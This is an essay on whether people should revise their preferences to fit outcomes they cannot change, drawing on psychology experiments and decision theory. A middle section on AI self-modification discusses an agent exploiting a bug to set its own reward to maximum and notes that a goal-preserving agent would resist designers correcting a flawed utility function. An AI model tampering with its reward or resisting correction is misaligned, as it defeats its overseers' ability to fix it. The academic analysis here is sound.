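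But these experiments don't fit Dorst's college story as well as they first seem to. Brehm's women chose their toasters, whereas Dorst was rejected by Pomona and Claremont McKenna. He was more like the people whose holidays were picked by a computer, and their ratings didn't change. He did choose to accept WashU's offer, but the effect of choosing on preferences can't easily explain his relief about a rejection he had no say in.

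Choosing also doesn't change preferences in every setting. Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large test with real money, which they preregistered by committing to their analysis before collecting the data. They first had people choose between a target lottery and another lottery that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that they could determine at random whether someone would reject or choose the target. For example, the target might offer a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and the worse lottery only a 27 per cent chance of the £4.70. People then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

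Each of the 586 people in the main analysis made eight of these later choices. Those who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This is strong evidence that picking something doesn't automatically make people want it more. It is weaker evidence against Dorst, because someone who has just taken the obviously better lottery has no disappointment to get over. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that difficult choices, where each option has advantages, are a separate question.

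Festinger's explanation also faces a problem from experiments in which researchers ask people to argue against their own opinions, for example by writing an essay. Dissonance theory predicts that people will change their opinions more if they feel free to refuse. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, a project with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories, cast doubt on whether these experiments provide robust evidence for the theory. That doesn't undo the free-choice results, but it makes it less safe to assume that dissonance explains them.

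### Before the choice or after it?

If people's preferences shift while they are deciding, rather than after the outcome is settled, the shift may have little to do with making the best of what they have.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, studied how 178 people's ratings of 100 snack foods changed during and after a choice. Participants rated every snack from 1 to 100, considered the snacks in pairs, and then rated each one again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred in each pair. The other two groups rated both snacks side by side while they were deciding, and these ratings were already further apart than the initial ones before anyone had reported a choice. People whose ratings spread more also tended to decide faster and more confidently. By the final ratings, the gap had narrowed, but it was still wider than at the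 start.

Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, explain how deciding could have this effect. Suppose someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly, mostly for their taste. When she has to choose between them, taste doesn't settle it, so she thinks about which is healthier and picks the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the snacks again, so she rates the orange higher. Lee and Pezzulo built models in which a person gathers evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. They ran simulations using the ratings of 457 people from earlier experiments, aiming to show that this process can produce spread by itself.

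They also cite a reason to think the spread isn't all random error. If it were, the first and second ratings should be equally good guides to what people chose. But in data from several earlier studies, the second ratings contained more information about the choice than the first. Something else had changed between the ratings, although it may have been what people were paying attention to.

The woman with the orange has changed how much weight she gives to health, much as the student came to care more about being close to his family, but she did it in order to choose. The student no longer has a choice to make, so he doesn't need to keep thinking until one college seems better. If changing weights in order to choose explains most of the spread, the free-choice experiments provide little evidence about people who are coming to terms with something they can't change.

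They are even weaker evidence about people who try to like something more, because the participants were only trying to rate and choose. Didyk's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Processes in Choice-Induced Preference Change*, came closer to testing deliberate reflection. After choosing between artworks, 107 people selected words that described the chosen and rejected works. Some had to reflect in a way that supported their choice, some in a way that went against it, and some in a neutral way. If thinking of good points is what makes people like their choice more, the supportive reflection should have increased the spread, but it didn't have the expected effect. One modest experiment with a short exercise can't show that reappraisal never works, especially for a student who has a whole summer to think about St. Louis. But it gives no support to the idea that people can produce the change on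 demand.

### How long does it last?

Early experiments on how long the spread lasts gave conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper about preferences for smells, describes two of them. In one, people chose between books, and the spread held steady for the half hour that researchers tracked it. In the other, people chose between jobs. Four minutes later they seemed to regret their choice, rating the rejected job higher and the chosen job lower. After fifteen minutes the usual spread had appeared, and after ninety it had gone. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show much about a four-year degree.

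In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot and colleagues (2012) asked 39 students to rate how happy they would be to holiday in each of 80 destinations, then to choose between similarly rated ones. The students rated the destinations again straight away, and once more two and a half to three years later. Sharot and colleagues concluded that the choices had changed the students' preferences and that the change had lasted until the final rating.

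Izuma and Murayama are not convinced. To allow for the artefact, Sharot and colleagues compared these choices with others that the students made only at the end, three years later. Choices made three years apart might differ in how accurately they reflect people's preferences, which would change the size of the artefact. They also note that Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the two sets of choices straight after choosing, but not three years later.

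Even if the change lasted, it was a change in how people rated holidays they had only imagined. Because the choices were hypothetical, the ratings can't show whether anyone who went to Greece after choosing it over Thailand had a better time as a result, which is what Dorst's argument requires.

### Photographs that people could not swap

Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert came closer to Dorst's case in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), because they varied whether the outcome was settled. They ran a photography course for students at Harvard. Each student took a roll of pictures, printed the best two and had to give one up. Some students had several days to swap the print they kept for the other one. The others had to make a final choice, because the print they gave up would be sent away at once.

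The students who couldn't swap their photographs liked them more than those who could. Chen and Risen's artefact doesn't easily explain this, since students in both groups had picked the print they preferred and differed only in whether they could change their choice. The result fits Dorst's idea that people come to appreciate an outcome once it is settled, and it suggests that keeping an option open can hinder this.

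Gilbert and Ebert also asked students to predict how much they would like their photographs, and these students didn't expect the chance to swap to matter. When other students could choose which version of the course to take, 66 per cent preferred the one that let them change their minds, as Gilbert reported in a 2004 talk. This was the version in which people had ended up less satisfied. If students don't expect this effect, they are probably not bringing it about on purpose. The finding partly supports and partly weakens Dorst's case, because people seem to have an ability that would help them but don't know when it works, so they may use it poorly.

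Lottie Bullens and colleagues later found, in *Keeping One's Options Open* (2011), that people who could still reverse a decision had less working memory available, apparently because they kept thinking about it. That would help explain why the students who could swap were less content, but the study did not repeat the photography course. The course also followed people's feelings about a photograph only for days, so it does not show that someone who has settled on a college will be happier there three years later.

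### Hotel attendants and a milkshake

Dorst also says that a person's mindset can affect hormone levels, body weight and blood pressure. If so, changing how you think about something might improve your health as well as your opinion of it. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments by the psychologist Alia Crum.

The first, which Crum published with Ellen Langer in 2007, involved 84 women who cleaned rooms in seven hotels. Crum and Langer told the women in some of the hotels, but not the others, that their work was good exercise and met official recommendations for an active life. Four weeks later, the women who were told this said they hadn't become more active, but they had lost about two pounds (0.9 kg) on average, and their systolic blood pressure had fallen by about 10 points.

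They may have been wrong about that. Crum and Langer relied on the women's own reports, and someone who has just learned that making beds is exercise may well make them more energetically. They also assigned whole hotels to one condition or the other, so differences between the hotels could have affected the results. When Dixie Stanforth and colleagues tried to replicate the finding in 2011, they didn't find the same physical benefits.

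In the second experiment, by Crum and three colleagues in 2011, 46 people drank the same 380-calorie milkshake on two occasions. The label described it once as an indulgent shake with 620 calories and once as a sensible one with 140. Levels of ghrelin, a hormone that rises when people are hungry, fell much more steeply after the "indulgent" shake. The result is striking but rests largely on one small sample and on changes over a single sitting.

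Neither experiment measured whether people came to value anything more. The hotel attendants learned something about their work, and the milkshake drinkers believed a false label. The student could at least copy the attendants, by finding out good things about WashU that he didn't know, but he couldn't copy the milkshake drinkers, because he would have to believe a label he had written himself and knew to be false.

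## Should the change be judged by the values held before it or after it?

Suppose the student visits St. Louis over the summer, finds plenty to like, and arrives at WashU much fonder of it than he was in April. He will probably be glad he made the effort, but he will be judging that effort by values he acquired along the way. The academic who took the job in finance would also be glad after ten years, but knowing this in advance didn't make the move look any better to her.

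WashU is worth 6 by his April values and 9 by the values he would have after revaluing. Revaluing itself subtracts 1 from the total. Whether he should revalue depends on which values he uses to score WashU.

| Values used | If he revalues | If he doesn't | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever values he will hold while he is there | 9 − 1 = 8 | 6 | Revalue |
| Earlier values, counting only the outcome | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 | Don't revalue |
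| Later values, counting only the outcome | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 | Don't revalue |
| Earlier values, counting his future enjoyment too | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 | 6 | Revalue |

People who favour judging by later values usually have the top row in mind. The student will have to live at WashU with the values he has by then, so it seems sensible to judge it by them. By those values, WashU scores 8 if he revalues and 6 if he doesn't.

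This comparison uses two different sets of values, as it did with the student who came to care less about freedom and more about his family. Revaluing is a waste of effort if judged by either set alone. Someone who loves WashU thinks it is a great place even for the students who sulk there.

Unlike the other rows, the bottom row assumes that he already cares in April about enjoying college. If liking WashU more would make him enjoy it more, and he values the extra enjoyment at 3, his earlier values favour revaluing by 8 to 6. They would still favour it if he valued the enjoyment at 2, but not at less than 1, the amount he loses by revaluing. It would take a separate argument to show that getting what he wants is a gain even without extra enjoyment.

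### Is 9 more than 6?

The top row also assumes that the 9 and the 6 are on the same scale. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, notes that a rational agent's preferences determine a utility function only up to an "affine transformation". This means that we can multiply all the utilities by any positive number *a*, and add any number *b*, and the new function will represent the same preferences:

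$$U'(o) = a\,U(o) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Temperature scales work the same way. Going from 10 degrees Celsius to 50 degrees Fahrenheit isn't a rise in temperature, because the scales have different zeros and units.

Suppose that after revaluing, the student puts WashU at 9, Pomona at 5 and his backup college at 1. We could halve these numbers to 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5. The order of the colleges and the proportions between the gaps would stay the same, so he would make the same choices, even between gambles. But WashU would seem to have fallen from 6 to 4.5. As with Broome's two functions for comfort and excitement, the rise from 6 to 9 isn't evidence of a gain if the numbers represent only preferences.

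One way to fix the scale is to set the best college he can imagine at 10 and the worst at 0, both before and after the change. A rise from 6 to 9 would then mean that WashU had moved closer to the best he can imagine. But this has odd results. A student who came to like every college more, by the same amount, would show no gain, while one who liked WashU no better than before but now thought less of all the colleges that rejected him could show a large gain.

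Measuring enjoyment instead would avoid the problem, but it assumes that enjoyment is what matters, and he may not have accepted that in April.

Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they compare utilities between people, since a utility of 9 for me may not be more than a utility of 6 for you. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew adapts several of their proposals to a person's "selves" at different times, and argues that we can compare those selves' values. If he is wrong, the top row of the table is meaningless, and so is any compromise that averages earlier and later values, but the rows that use only one set of values would still make sense.

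### Why an agent might protect its goals

People who study artificial intelligence have a practical interest in this question, because a computer program might be able to rewrite its own goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self is still pursuing them.

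Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate the argument with a machine that wants to make paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and wanting paperclips will probably result in more of them.

A student who still hoped to transfer to Pomona could reason the same way. If he came to love WashU, he would probably never apply to transfer, so by his present values he would do better to stay a little discontented.

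Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for situations where it fails. In one of their models, the agent acts on the world at each step and also picks its utility function for the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less, by a factor of γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time.

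Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its current utility function, but doesn't take into account that changing the function would change how it acts.
- A **realistic** agent also scores the future by its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a change would affect what it does later.

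Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step *t*, and let $h_k$ be everything that has happened up to and including step *k*. The hedonistic and realistic agents then maximise these two sums:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

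The important difference is that the hedonistic agent uses a new function, $u_{k+1}$, for each step, while the realistic agent uses its present function, $u_t$, throughout.

Suppose designers want an artificial agent to play good chess. The agent types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether it makes legal moves and wins. Then it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens.

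A hedonistic agent will use the command. Everitt and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 14. Let *u′* be the utility function that gives every situation a 1, and let π′ be the policy (the agent's complete plan of action) of always choosing *u′*. For any other policy π and any history *h*,

$$V^{\text{he},\pi}(h) \;\le\; V^{\text{he},\pi'}(h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^{\text{he}}$ is the value of a policy to a hedonistic agent. If γ is 0.9, for example, always choosing *u′* is worth 10, the highest possible score. Playing chess well can't raise that score, so the agent may play terribly from then on. At worst, it would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score.

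The ignorant agent is indifferent between using the command and not using it, so it might wreck its chess by accident.

The realistic agent won't use the command. It can predict that a future self who is equally satisfied with every move will lose more games, and by its current utility function losing is bad. Theorem 16 makes this general. Suppose the agent's initial policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic standard, and let π_t be whatever policy it has adopted by step *t*. Then for every history *h* that the agent actually reaches,

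$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

$Q_1^{\text{re}}$ is the value of taking an action after a given history, according to the agent's original utility function. So however the agent has modified itself, each action it takes is exactly as good, by that utility function, as the action its original policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse by the original utility function after some observation the agent might make, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so the agent doesn't adopt it.

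The theorem doesn't rule out all changes. For example, a realistic agent can rewrite itself to run faster, as long as it does no worse by its original standard.

Omohundro's argument for why an agent would keep its goals also doesn't show that those goals are any good. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers make a mistake in the initial utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Similarly, an eighteen-year-old who cared only about a college's ranking could use Omohundro's argument to avoid ever outgrowing that concern.

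### When there is nothing left to protect

The chess agent protects its goal because it still has games to play. The student bound for WashU has no such reason if his April utility function concerns only which college he attends and he is certain to attend WashU. Every future he can still reach is then worth 6 by that function, whatever he comes to want. If revaluing subtracts 1, he gets 5.

A realistic agent in his position would be indifferent to changing its utility function if the change had no downside, and would avoid it if it had any. The equation in Theorem 16 still holds, but only because no change of attitude could make him do worse by his April values. Omohundro's argument gives him no reason to keep his old valuation of WashU, but his April values give him no reason to change it.

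Someone who looked only at his remaining choices might not notice that he had changed. Suppose he values living in a dormitory at 1 and renting a flat at 2. In April, going to WashU and living in the dormitory is worth 7 in total, and going there and renting is worth 8. After he revalues WashU, both totals rise by 3, to 10 and 11, so he still prefers the flat by the same margin. The change would show up only when he compared WashU with colleges he can't attend.

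The chess agent could do something similar after losing a game. If it rewrote itself to give that one lost game a 1 and kept scoring future games as before, it would play just as well next time, so the change would do no harm by its original standard. Giving everything a 1 would be harmful by that standard, because the agent would then have no reason to win future games.

People can't usually edit their values so precisely. A student who comes to love WashU may also come to care about its football team, or decide to stay in St. Louis after graduating instead of moving to California. If he would have objected to these choices in April, Omohundro's argument applies again. Even after an outcome is settled, many choices that depend on how the person feels about it are still open.

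Theorem 16 also relies on an assumption that doesn't fit the student. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on which utility function it has chosen, and that its utility doesn't directly depend on this either. This is reasonable for a chess program, since the position on the board is the same whichever utility function the program has chosen. But Dorst thinks the student's four years will go better *because* he likes WashU more. If in April he cares about enjoying college, he can score the future entirely by his current values, like a realistic agent, and still find revaluing worthwhile.

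The student might worry that he is more like the hedonistic chess agent, which gets a perfect score by making the score meaningless. Miller and colleagues discuss a related case in which an agent tampers with the internal memory that records its progress instead of making any progress. They think such an agent never had the goal we thought it had, because it always wanted a high number in its memory and found an easy way to get one.

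The student isn't doing this if his goal in April was to be happy at college. If he wanted the freedom he associated with the West Coast, the worry is fair.

### Giving weight to both

A natural compromise is to give some weight to both the earlier and the later values. Ignoring the later values seems too rigid, since people have to live with them, but judging by them alone seems too permissive, since that would endorse what the chess agent did.

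*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) presents an economic model in which people can choose "worldviews" that shape how they judge their own experiences. When they evaluate a possible future, they put a weight of λ on their current worldview and 1 − λ on the one they would have by then. The paper calls the trait that sets these weights "mindset flexibility".

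For the student, the value of revaluing is

$$\lambda \times 6 + (1-\lambda)\times 9 - 1 = 8 - 3\lambda$$

Not revaluing is worth 6, so he should revalue if λ is less than 2/3. For example, if he weights his current and later values equally, revaluing is worth 6.5.

Without the cost, he should revalue for any λ below 1. WashU scores 6 under his current worldview even if he adopts another, so that part of the sum is fixed, and adopting a worldview under which WashU scores higher raises the other part. Bernheim and colleagues use the same reasoning in their online appendix to prove that people in a simple version of the model never stop halfway between two worldviews. Once they know what they will do, they do best to adopt the worldview under which it scores higher.

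The weights have a different effect when the outcome is still open. Suppose Pomona had accepted the student too, and it is worth 8 by his April values. He could keep those values and go to Pomona, or revalue WashU and go there, which is worth 8 − 3λ. He should choose Pomona if he gives his April values any weight. So a student can be willing to revalue a college he is stuck with and still take a better offer when he has one.

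This describes the disagreement neatly but doesn't settle it. Bernheim and colleagues treat mindset flexibility as a trait that helps to explain what people do. A student with a λ of 0.6 will revalue and one with a λ of 0.7 won't, but the formula doesn't show that either is making a mistake.

Pettigrew is more concerned with what people *should* do. He discusses someone deciding whether to adopt a child. They now value time with friends more than time with family, so they would rather not adopt. If they do adopt, they will come to value family more and will prefer life with the child. If they don't, their values will stay the same and they will prefer life without one.

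To handle such cases, Pettigrew distinguishes a person's "local" utility function, which represents what they value at one particular time, from the "global" one they should use to make decisions. The global utility of an outcome *o* is a weighted sum of its local utilities at all the times in the person's life:

$$u(o) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \beta_{j}\, \ell_{j}(o), \qquad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the person's local utility function at time *j* and $\beta_j$ is how much it counts. Unlike Bernheim and colleagues' formula, this one includes past values as well as present and future ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew says he thinks of himself in these situations as a kind of collective of many selves who disagree. He wrote a book about the problem after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

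Suppose the student's past and present selves value WashU at 6, his future self will value it at 9 if he revalues and 6 if he doesn't, and the three selves' weights add up to 1. If his future self has a weight of β, revaluing is worth 6 + 3β − 1, compared with 6 if he doesn't, so he should revalue if β is more than 1/3. Because the outcome is settled, his past and present selves value WashU at 6 whether or not he revalues. Their weights affect the decision only by reducing the weight left for his future self.

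Setting the weights is the hard part. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. This would let a left-wing voter largely ignore the opinions of the right-wing voter she might become. But it would also let someone dismiss the parent they might become, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if they decide not to adopt just because that parent's values are so different from their own. Asking which values they would like to have doesn't help, because the answer may change too. Someone who now wants to value friends above family may want the reverse once they are a parent.

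Revaluing makes this problem worse because the student is deciding what his future self will think as well as predicting it, and he is doing so partly to get a better score. He is like a politician who wins a vote by recruiting new voters who already agree with him. If the future self gets the same weight whatever he is like, the student should make him as easy to please as possible.

Giving less weight to selves with very different values would limit this. Suppose the student's future self gets a weight of 0.6 if he comes to like WashU by getting to know it, but only 0.3 if hypnosis makes him like it by changing most of what he cares about. Revaluing is then worth 6.8 by the first method and 5.9 by the second. But similarity doesn't seem to be quite the right test, because people sometimes change a great deal for the better.

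Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that no formula of this kind can be enough, because it leaves out something people need to know. He gives two examples with exactly the same structure. In both, a person can either make sure of keeping their current preference or take a 50 per cent chance that it will reverse.

In Spohn's first example, he is looking at a beautiful travel brochure in the evening and badly wants to book a €3,000 trip. He can resolve to book it in the morning without further thought, or he can sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the second, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell cheap souvenirs for €20, and he doesn't want any. He can ignore the hawkers, or he can listen to them and risk being talked into buying something.

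Many people would sleep on the trip but ignore the hawkers, letting their preference change in one case and protecting it in the other, even though the utilities and probabilities are identical. Spohn thinks the missing information is whether the person regards the later point of view as better or worse than the present one. We usually trust ourselves more after a night's sleep and less after a sales pitch.

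This seems right, and it helps with the student's case. If he comes to like WashU by visiting it and talking to people who study there, he can regard his new view as an improvement on his earlier judgement, which he based mostly on pictures of California. He may not want to take his new enthusiasm so seriously if it comes from a weekend of free drinks and flattery from the admissions office.

Spohn doesn't have a method for building this into decision theory. This approach also doesn't completely avoid the choice between earlier and later values, since the student has to decide in April which ways of changing his mind he trusts. But he can make that judgement without first deciding how good WashU is, and he is less likely to regret it later. Someone who got to know a place and ended up loving it will probably still think that getting to know it was a good way to decide.

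### Changing what you want in order to get it

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks a rational person should choose by their current preferences alone. Unlike Omohundro, he thinks this is often a reason to change those preferences.

*Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh, 1993) describes a case in which you want as many of MacIntosh's marbles as you can get. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers to give you five if you come to want exactly five, because then you won't try to steal the rest. If you refuse, you get none. Five is more than none, so judged by your current preference, you should give that preference up.

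In a stranger version, he will give you the five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. MacIntosh thinks you should still accept. You will end up with five marbles you wish you didn't have, but you are choosing now, when you want marbles. The student's situation is the reverse, because he doesn't get what he wanted but comes to want what he gets.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, gives a more serious example. A nuclear power wants to minimise harm to everyone. An enemy will attack it unless the enemy expects retaliation. But once an attack has happened, retaliating would only kill more people, so the nuclear power wouldn't do it. The enemy knows this, so threatening to retaliate doesn't deter the attack.

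MacIntosh's solution is for the country to come to prefer retaliation for its own sake if attacked. He supposes that retaliating would cause 50 units of harm, so that a willingness to refrain is worth 50. If the country acquires the new preference, there is a 99 per cent chance that it prevents 100 units of harm and a 1 per cent chance that 100 units of harm occur:

$$0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 100 = 98$$

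(MacIntosh gives 97.9.) By the country's original preference for less harm, acquiring a preference for retaliation is much better than not acquiring it.

MacIntosh argues that the country has no reason to drop its new preference if the enemy attacks anyway, even though the preference has failed to prevent the attack. The country adopted the preference as a means of preventing harm, but it now prefers retaliation as an end, and after an attack it no longer wants to minimise harm. He adds that the country should adopt a more careful preference in the first place, for retaliating only against enemies that the threat could have deterred. Retaliating against an enemy that was always going to attack would serve no purpose by the original preference.

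This conclusion is disturbing because the country's wish to avoid harm leads it to become one that might kill millions for no further benefit. But it shows that Omohundro's argument has exceptions, since an agent can sometimes achieve its current goals better by giving them up.

Gregory Kavka, who invented the toxin puzzle, refereed MacIntosh's paper and asked whether this change of values was a form of stoicism. MacIntosh takes stoicism to be the view that people shouldn't care about what they can't affect, or that they should want only what is going to happen anyway. He replies that stoics give in to the inevitable, whereas his advice is to "change the world by changing your values". The country with the new preference, for instance, is less likely to be attacked.

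By this test, the student is a stoic. He is going to WashU regardless of what he wants, and he is trying to want it because he is going. MacIntosh's argument therefore supports the change only if liking WashU would get him something else he already wants.

The theory that would support him is one MacIntosh describes but rejects. It holds that rational people try to maximise the satisfaction they will get over their lives from having their preferences fulfilled while they hold them. It gives future preferences the same standing as present ones, and MacIntosh calls it "stoicist" because it implies people should want only what they can get.

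MacIntosh's main objection is that it is rational for people to buy life insurance so that their families won't be poor after they die, even though they won't be alive to get any satisfaction from it. He concludes that rational people aim to make the world the way they now want it to be, rather than to be satisfied.

He also thinks that people can't always give their present and future preferences equal standing. He imagines someone who wants to spend all their money on films but at fifty will wish they had bought a house. They can't choose as if they preferred both films to a house and a house to films.

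These objections count against the claim that satisfaction is the *only* thing worth aiming at, but they don't show that aiming at it is irrational. MacIntosh accepts that some people now want their future preferences to be satisfied. When these people plan for their later selves, they are acting on a current preference. The student is probably one of them, since most eighteen-year-olds care whether they will be content at twenty.

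### Can a settled outcome meet the conditions?

Miller and colleagues describe when an artificial agent would have a reason to do what MacIntosh recommends. They think that three conditions cover most cases:

1. The agent expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. It cares about how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can see, at least in part, what its utility function is.

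For example, an artificial agent might promise Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it would gain nothing by paying, so she doesn't believe the promise and is mean instead. If the agent could visibly change its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would be nice, and the agent would do better by its old utility function, even after paying her. MacIntosh's nuclear-armed country meets the same conditions, because its enemy responds to the preferences it can see the country has.

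The student is going to WashU no matter how anyone responds. If the values he held in April concern only which college he attends, he can't meet the first condition, however many people notice his change of heart.

But other people can affect what his time there is like. His roommates may be friendlier to someone who clearly wants to be there than to someone who keeps talking about California, and a professor may put more effort into teaching him. If in April he already wanted friends and good teaching, coming to like WashU could help him get them, and liking it sincerely may work better than pretending. He would then meet all three conditions. But he would gain better friendships and teaching, neither of which was settled when he got his place.

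Miller and colleagues also allow for an agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function. A human example would be a student who has always wanted to be someone who makes the best of things. Judged by his April values, he could gain from the change even if nobody else noticed it. But as with the toaster and the good attitude, the outcome he cares about then includes his own attitude, which isn't settled.

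Kusser and Spohn pointed out that wanting something can make a person happier with it, even if it doesn't change what anyone does. So if the student already wanted to enjoy college when he was still hoping for Pomona, he can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

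## Does wanting what you have make your life go better?

The student bound for WashU has a good reason to come to like it if he has always wanted to enjoy college and liking WashU would help him do so. But suppose he would be equally cheerful there either way. He could still switch from wanting Pomona to wanting WashU, and he would then have what he wants. Whether this would make his life better depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it.

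### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers mostly choose between three accounts of well-being: hedonism, desire theories and the objective list (Plant 2025, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*).

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people and only pain is bad for them. On this view, liking WashU helps the student only if it makes him feel better. But the source of the pleasure doesn't matter, so if coming to like WashU would give him as much pleasure as getting into Pomona, the two would be equally good for him.

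According to desire satisfactionism, a life goes better for a person when the world is as that person desires. In the simplest version, satisfied desires add to well-being (*W*) and frustrated desires subtract from it, in proportion to their strength (*s*):

$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied}} s_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{frustrated}} s_i$$

Suppose that in April the student's desire to go to Pomona has a strength of 6 and he has no desire to go to WashU. If he goes to WashU and his desires stay the same, he gets −6. He would get +6 if Pomona reversed its decision and admitted him, but also if he lost his desire for Pomona and came to want WashU just as strongly. So he seems to gain as much by changing his desires as by changing the world, even if he feels no different.

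However, satisfying some kinds of desire may not make your life go better. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes between being disposed to try to get something and being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters for well-being. A student who joins every club at WashU out of duty is trying to make college work, but he may feel no attraction to any of it, in which case succeeding might do him little good.

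On an objective list theory, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. The student gains from liking WashU if it helps him get more of these, perhaps because he makes friends more easily. But objective lists often include satisfied desires too, and anyone who accepts such a list also has to decide whether satisfying a desire counts for as much when someone acquired it to match what they already had.

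Social scientists often use another standard, which is how satisfied people are with their lives. Plant argues that this standard is a type of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. By this standard, the student gains only if liking his college makes him more satisfied with his life overall.

### The pilot and the pill

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that satisfying your desires is a better way of looking after yourself than changing them. His main example is Faith, a well-respected Air Force pilot who has wanted to be an astronaut for years. She can either take one last set of tests and become an astronaut, or take a pill that will permanently change her values so that she prefers being a pilot.

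Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way. He still thinks prudence requires her to become an astronaut, meaning that she should do so for her own sake.

As Dorsey (2018) points out in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Faith's pill is easy to take and certain to work, so we can't explain this by saying that changing what you want is difficult and might not work. Counting only the preferences she would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly doesn't help either, because the pill could change those as well.

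Dorsey's own explanation uses a "prudential ordering", a ranked list of the things that would be good for a person at a particular time. If a desire theory is correct, the list contains whatever the person wants at that time, with what they want most at the top. Dorsey thinks that reasons come from the items on this list, not from the person's "welfare score", which is how well off the person would be overall.

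Faith's ordering can change, so Dorsey has to say which versions of it count. If only her ordering at the moment of choosing counted, she would clearly have more reason to become an astronaut. But he thinks her past and future orderings count too. Without some restriction, this would mean that taking the pill was justified only because she took it, since being a pilot would then be in her ordering for the rest of her life.

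Dorsey thinks that an act can't create its own justification in this way. A fact that becomes a reason for doing something only once you do it can't count in favour of doing it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, works out the principle this seems to require. A person has a prudential reason to do something if it would bring about a good that is on one of their past, present or future orderings *whether or not they do it*. The reason is stronger if the good is on more of these orderings, or higher up.

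| | On Faith's orderings if she becomes an astronaut | On Faith's orderings if she takes the pill | On an ordering either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being an astronaut | Before and after the choice | Before the choice | Yes |
| Being a pilot | Never | After the choice | No |

Being an astronaut meets the criterion and being a pilot doesn't, so Faith has a reason to take the tests but no reason to take the pill.

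This argument depends on what is good about a satisfied desire. It could be the object of the desire, such as being an astronaut, or the combination of having the object and wanting it. On the combination view, the pill would bring about something good, since Faith would both be a pilot and want to be one. Dorsey therefore needs the object view. On that view, the pill produces nothing good that wasn't already there, because Faith is already a pilot. It only changes whether being a pilot counts as good for her.

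Dorsey calls taking the pill itself "aprudent", meaning that prudence gives Faith no reason for or against it. Her mistake, if she takes it, is failing to become an astronaut. Dorst's student can't make the same kind of mistake, because Pomona has rejected him. So Dorsey's theory doesn't imply that it is imprudent for the student to come to want WashU. But it gives him no reason to do so either, unless the change would bring him something else he values anyway, such as enjoyment or friends.

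### Longer thought and a coat of paint

Heathwood thinks Faith has just as much reason to take the pill as to become an astronaut, because both lives have the same welfare score. If she would be equally well off either way, it is hard to see how one choice could be more prudent than the other. On what he calls the Standard View, people have a prudential reason to do whatever brings about something good for them, and the strength of that reason matches the size of the good.

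Dorsey's view also has the stranger consequence that doing what is best for you can be a mistake, even when only your own sake matters. Suppose Faith has a desire of strength 8 to be an astronaut, and a stronger pill would give her a desire of strength 10 to be a pilot. If her well-being depends on getting what she wants while she wants it, she would be better off taking the pill. Dorsey has to say that, for her own sake, she still shouldn't take it.

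Someone who shares Dorsey's reaction to Faith could avoid this by adopting a different theory of well-being. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a view on which your future good is what you would want *now* if you could foresee and vividly imagine the results of all your options. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on this view she would be better off as one. But the view gives no weight to the values she will have later.

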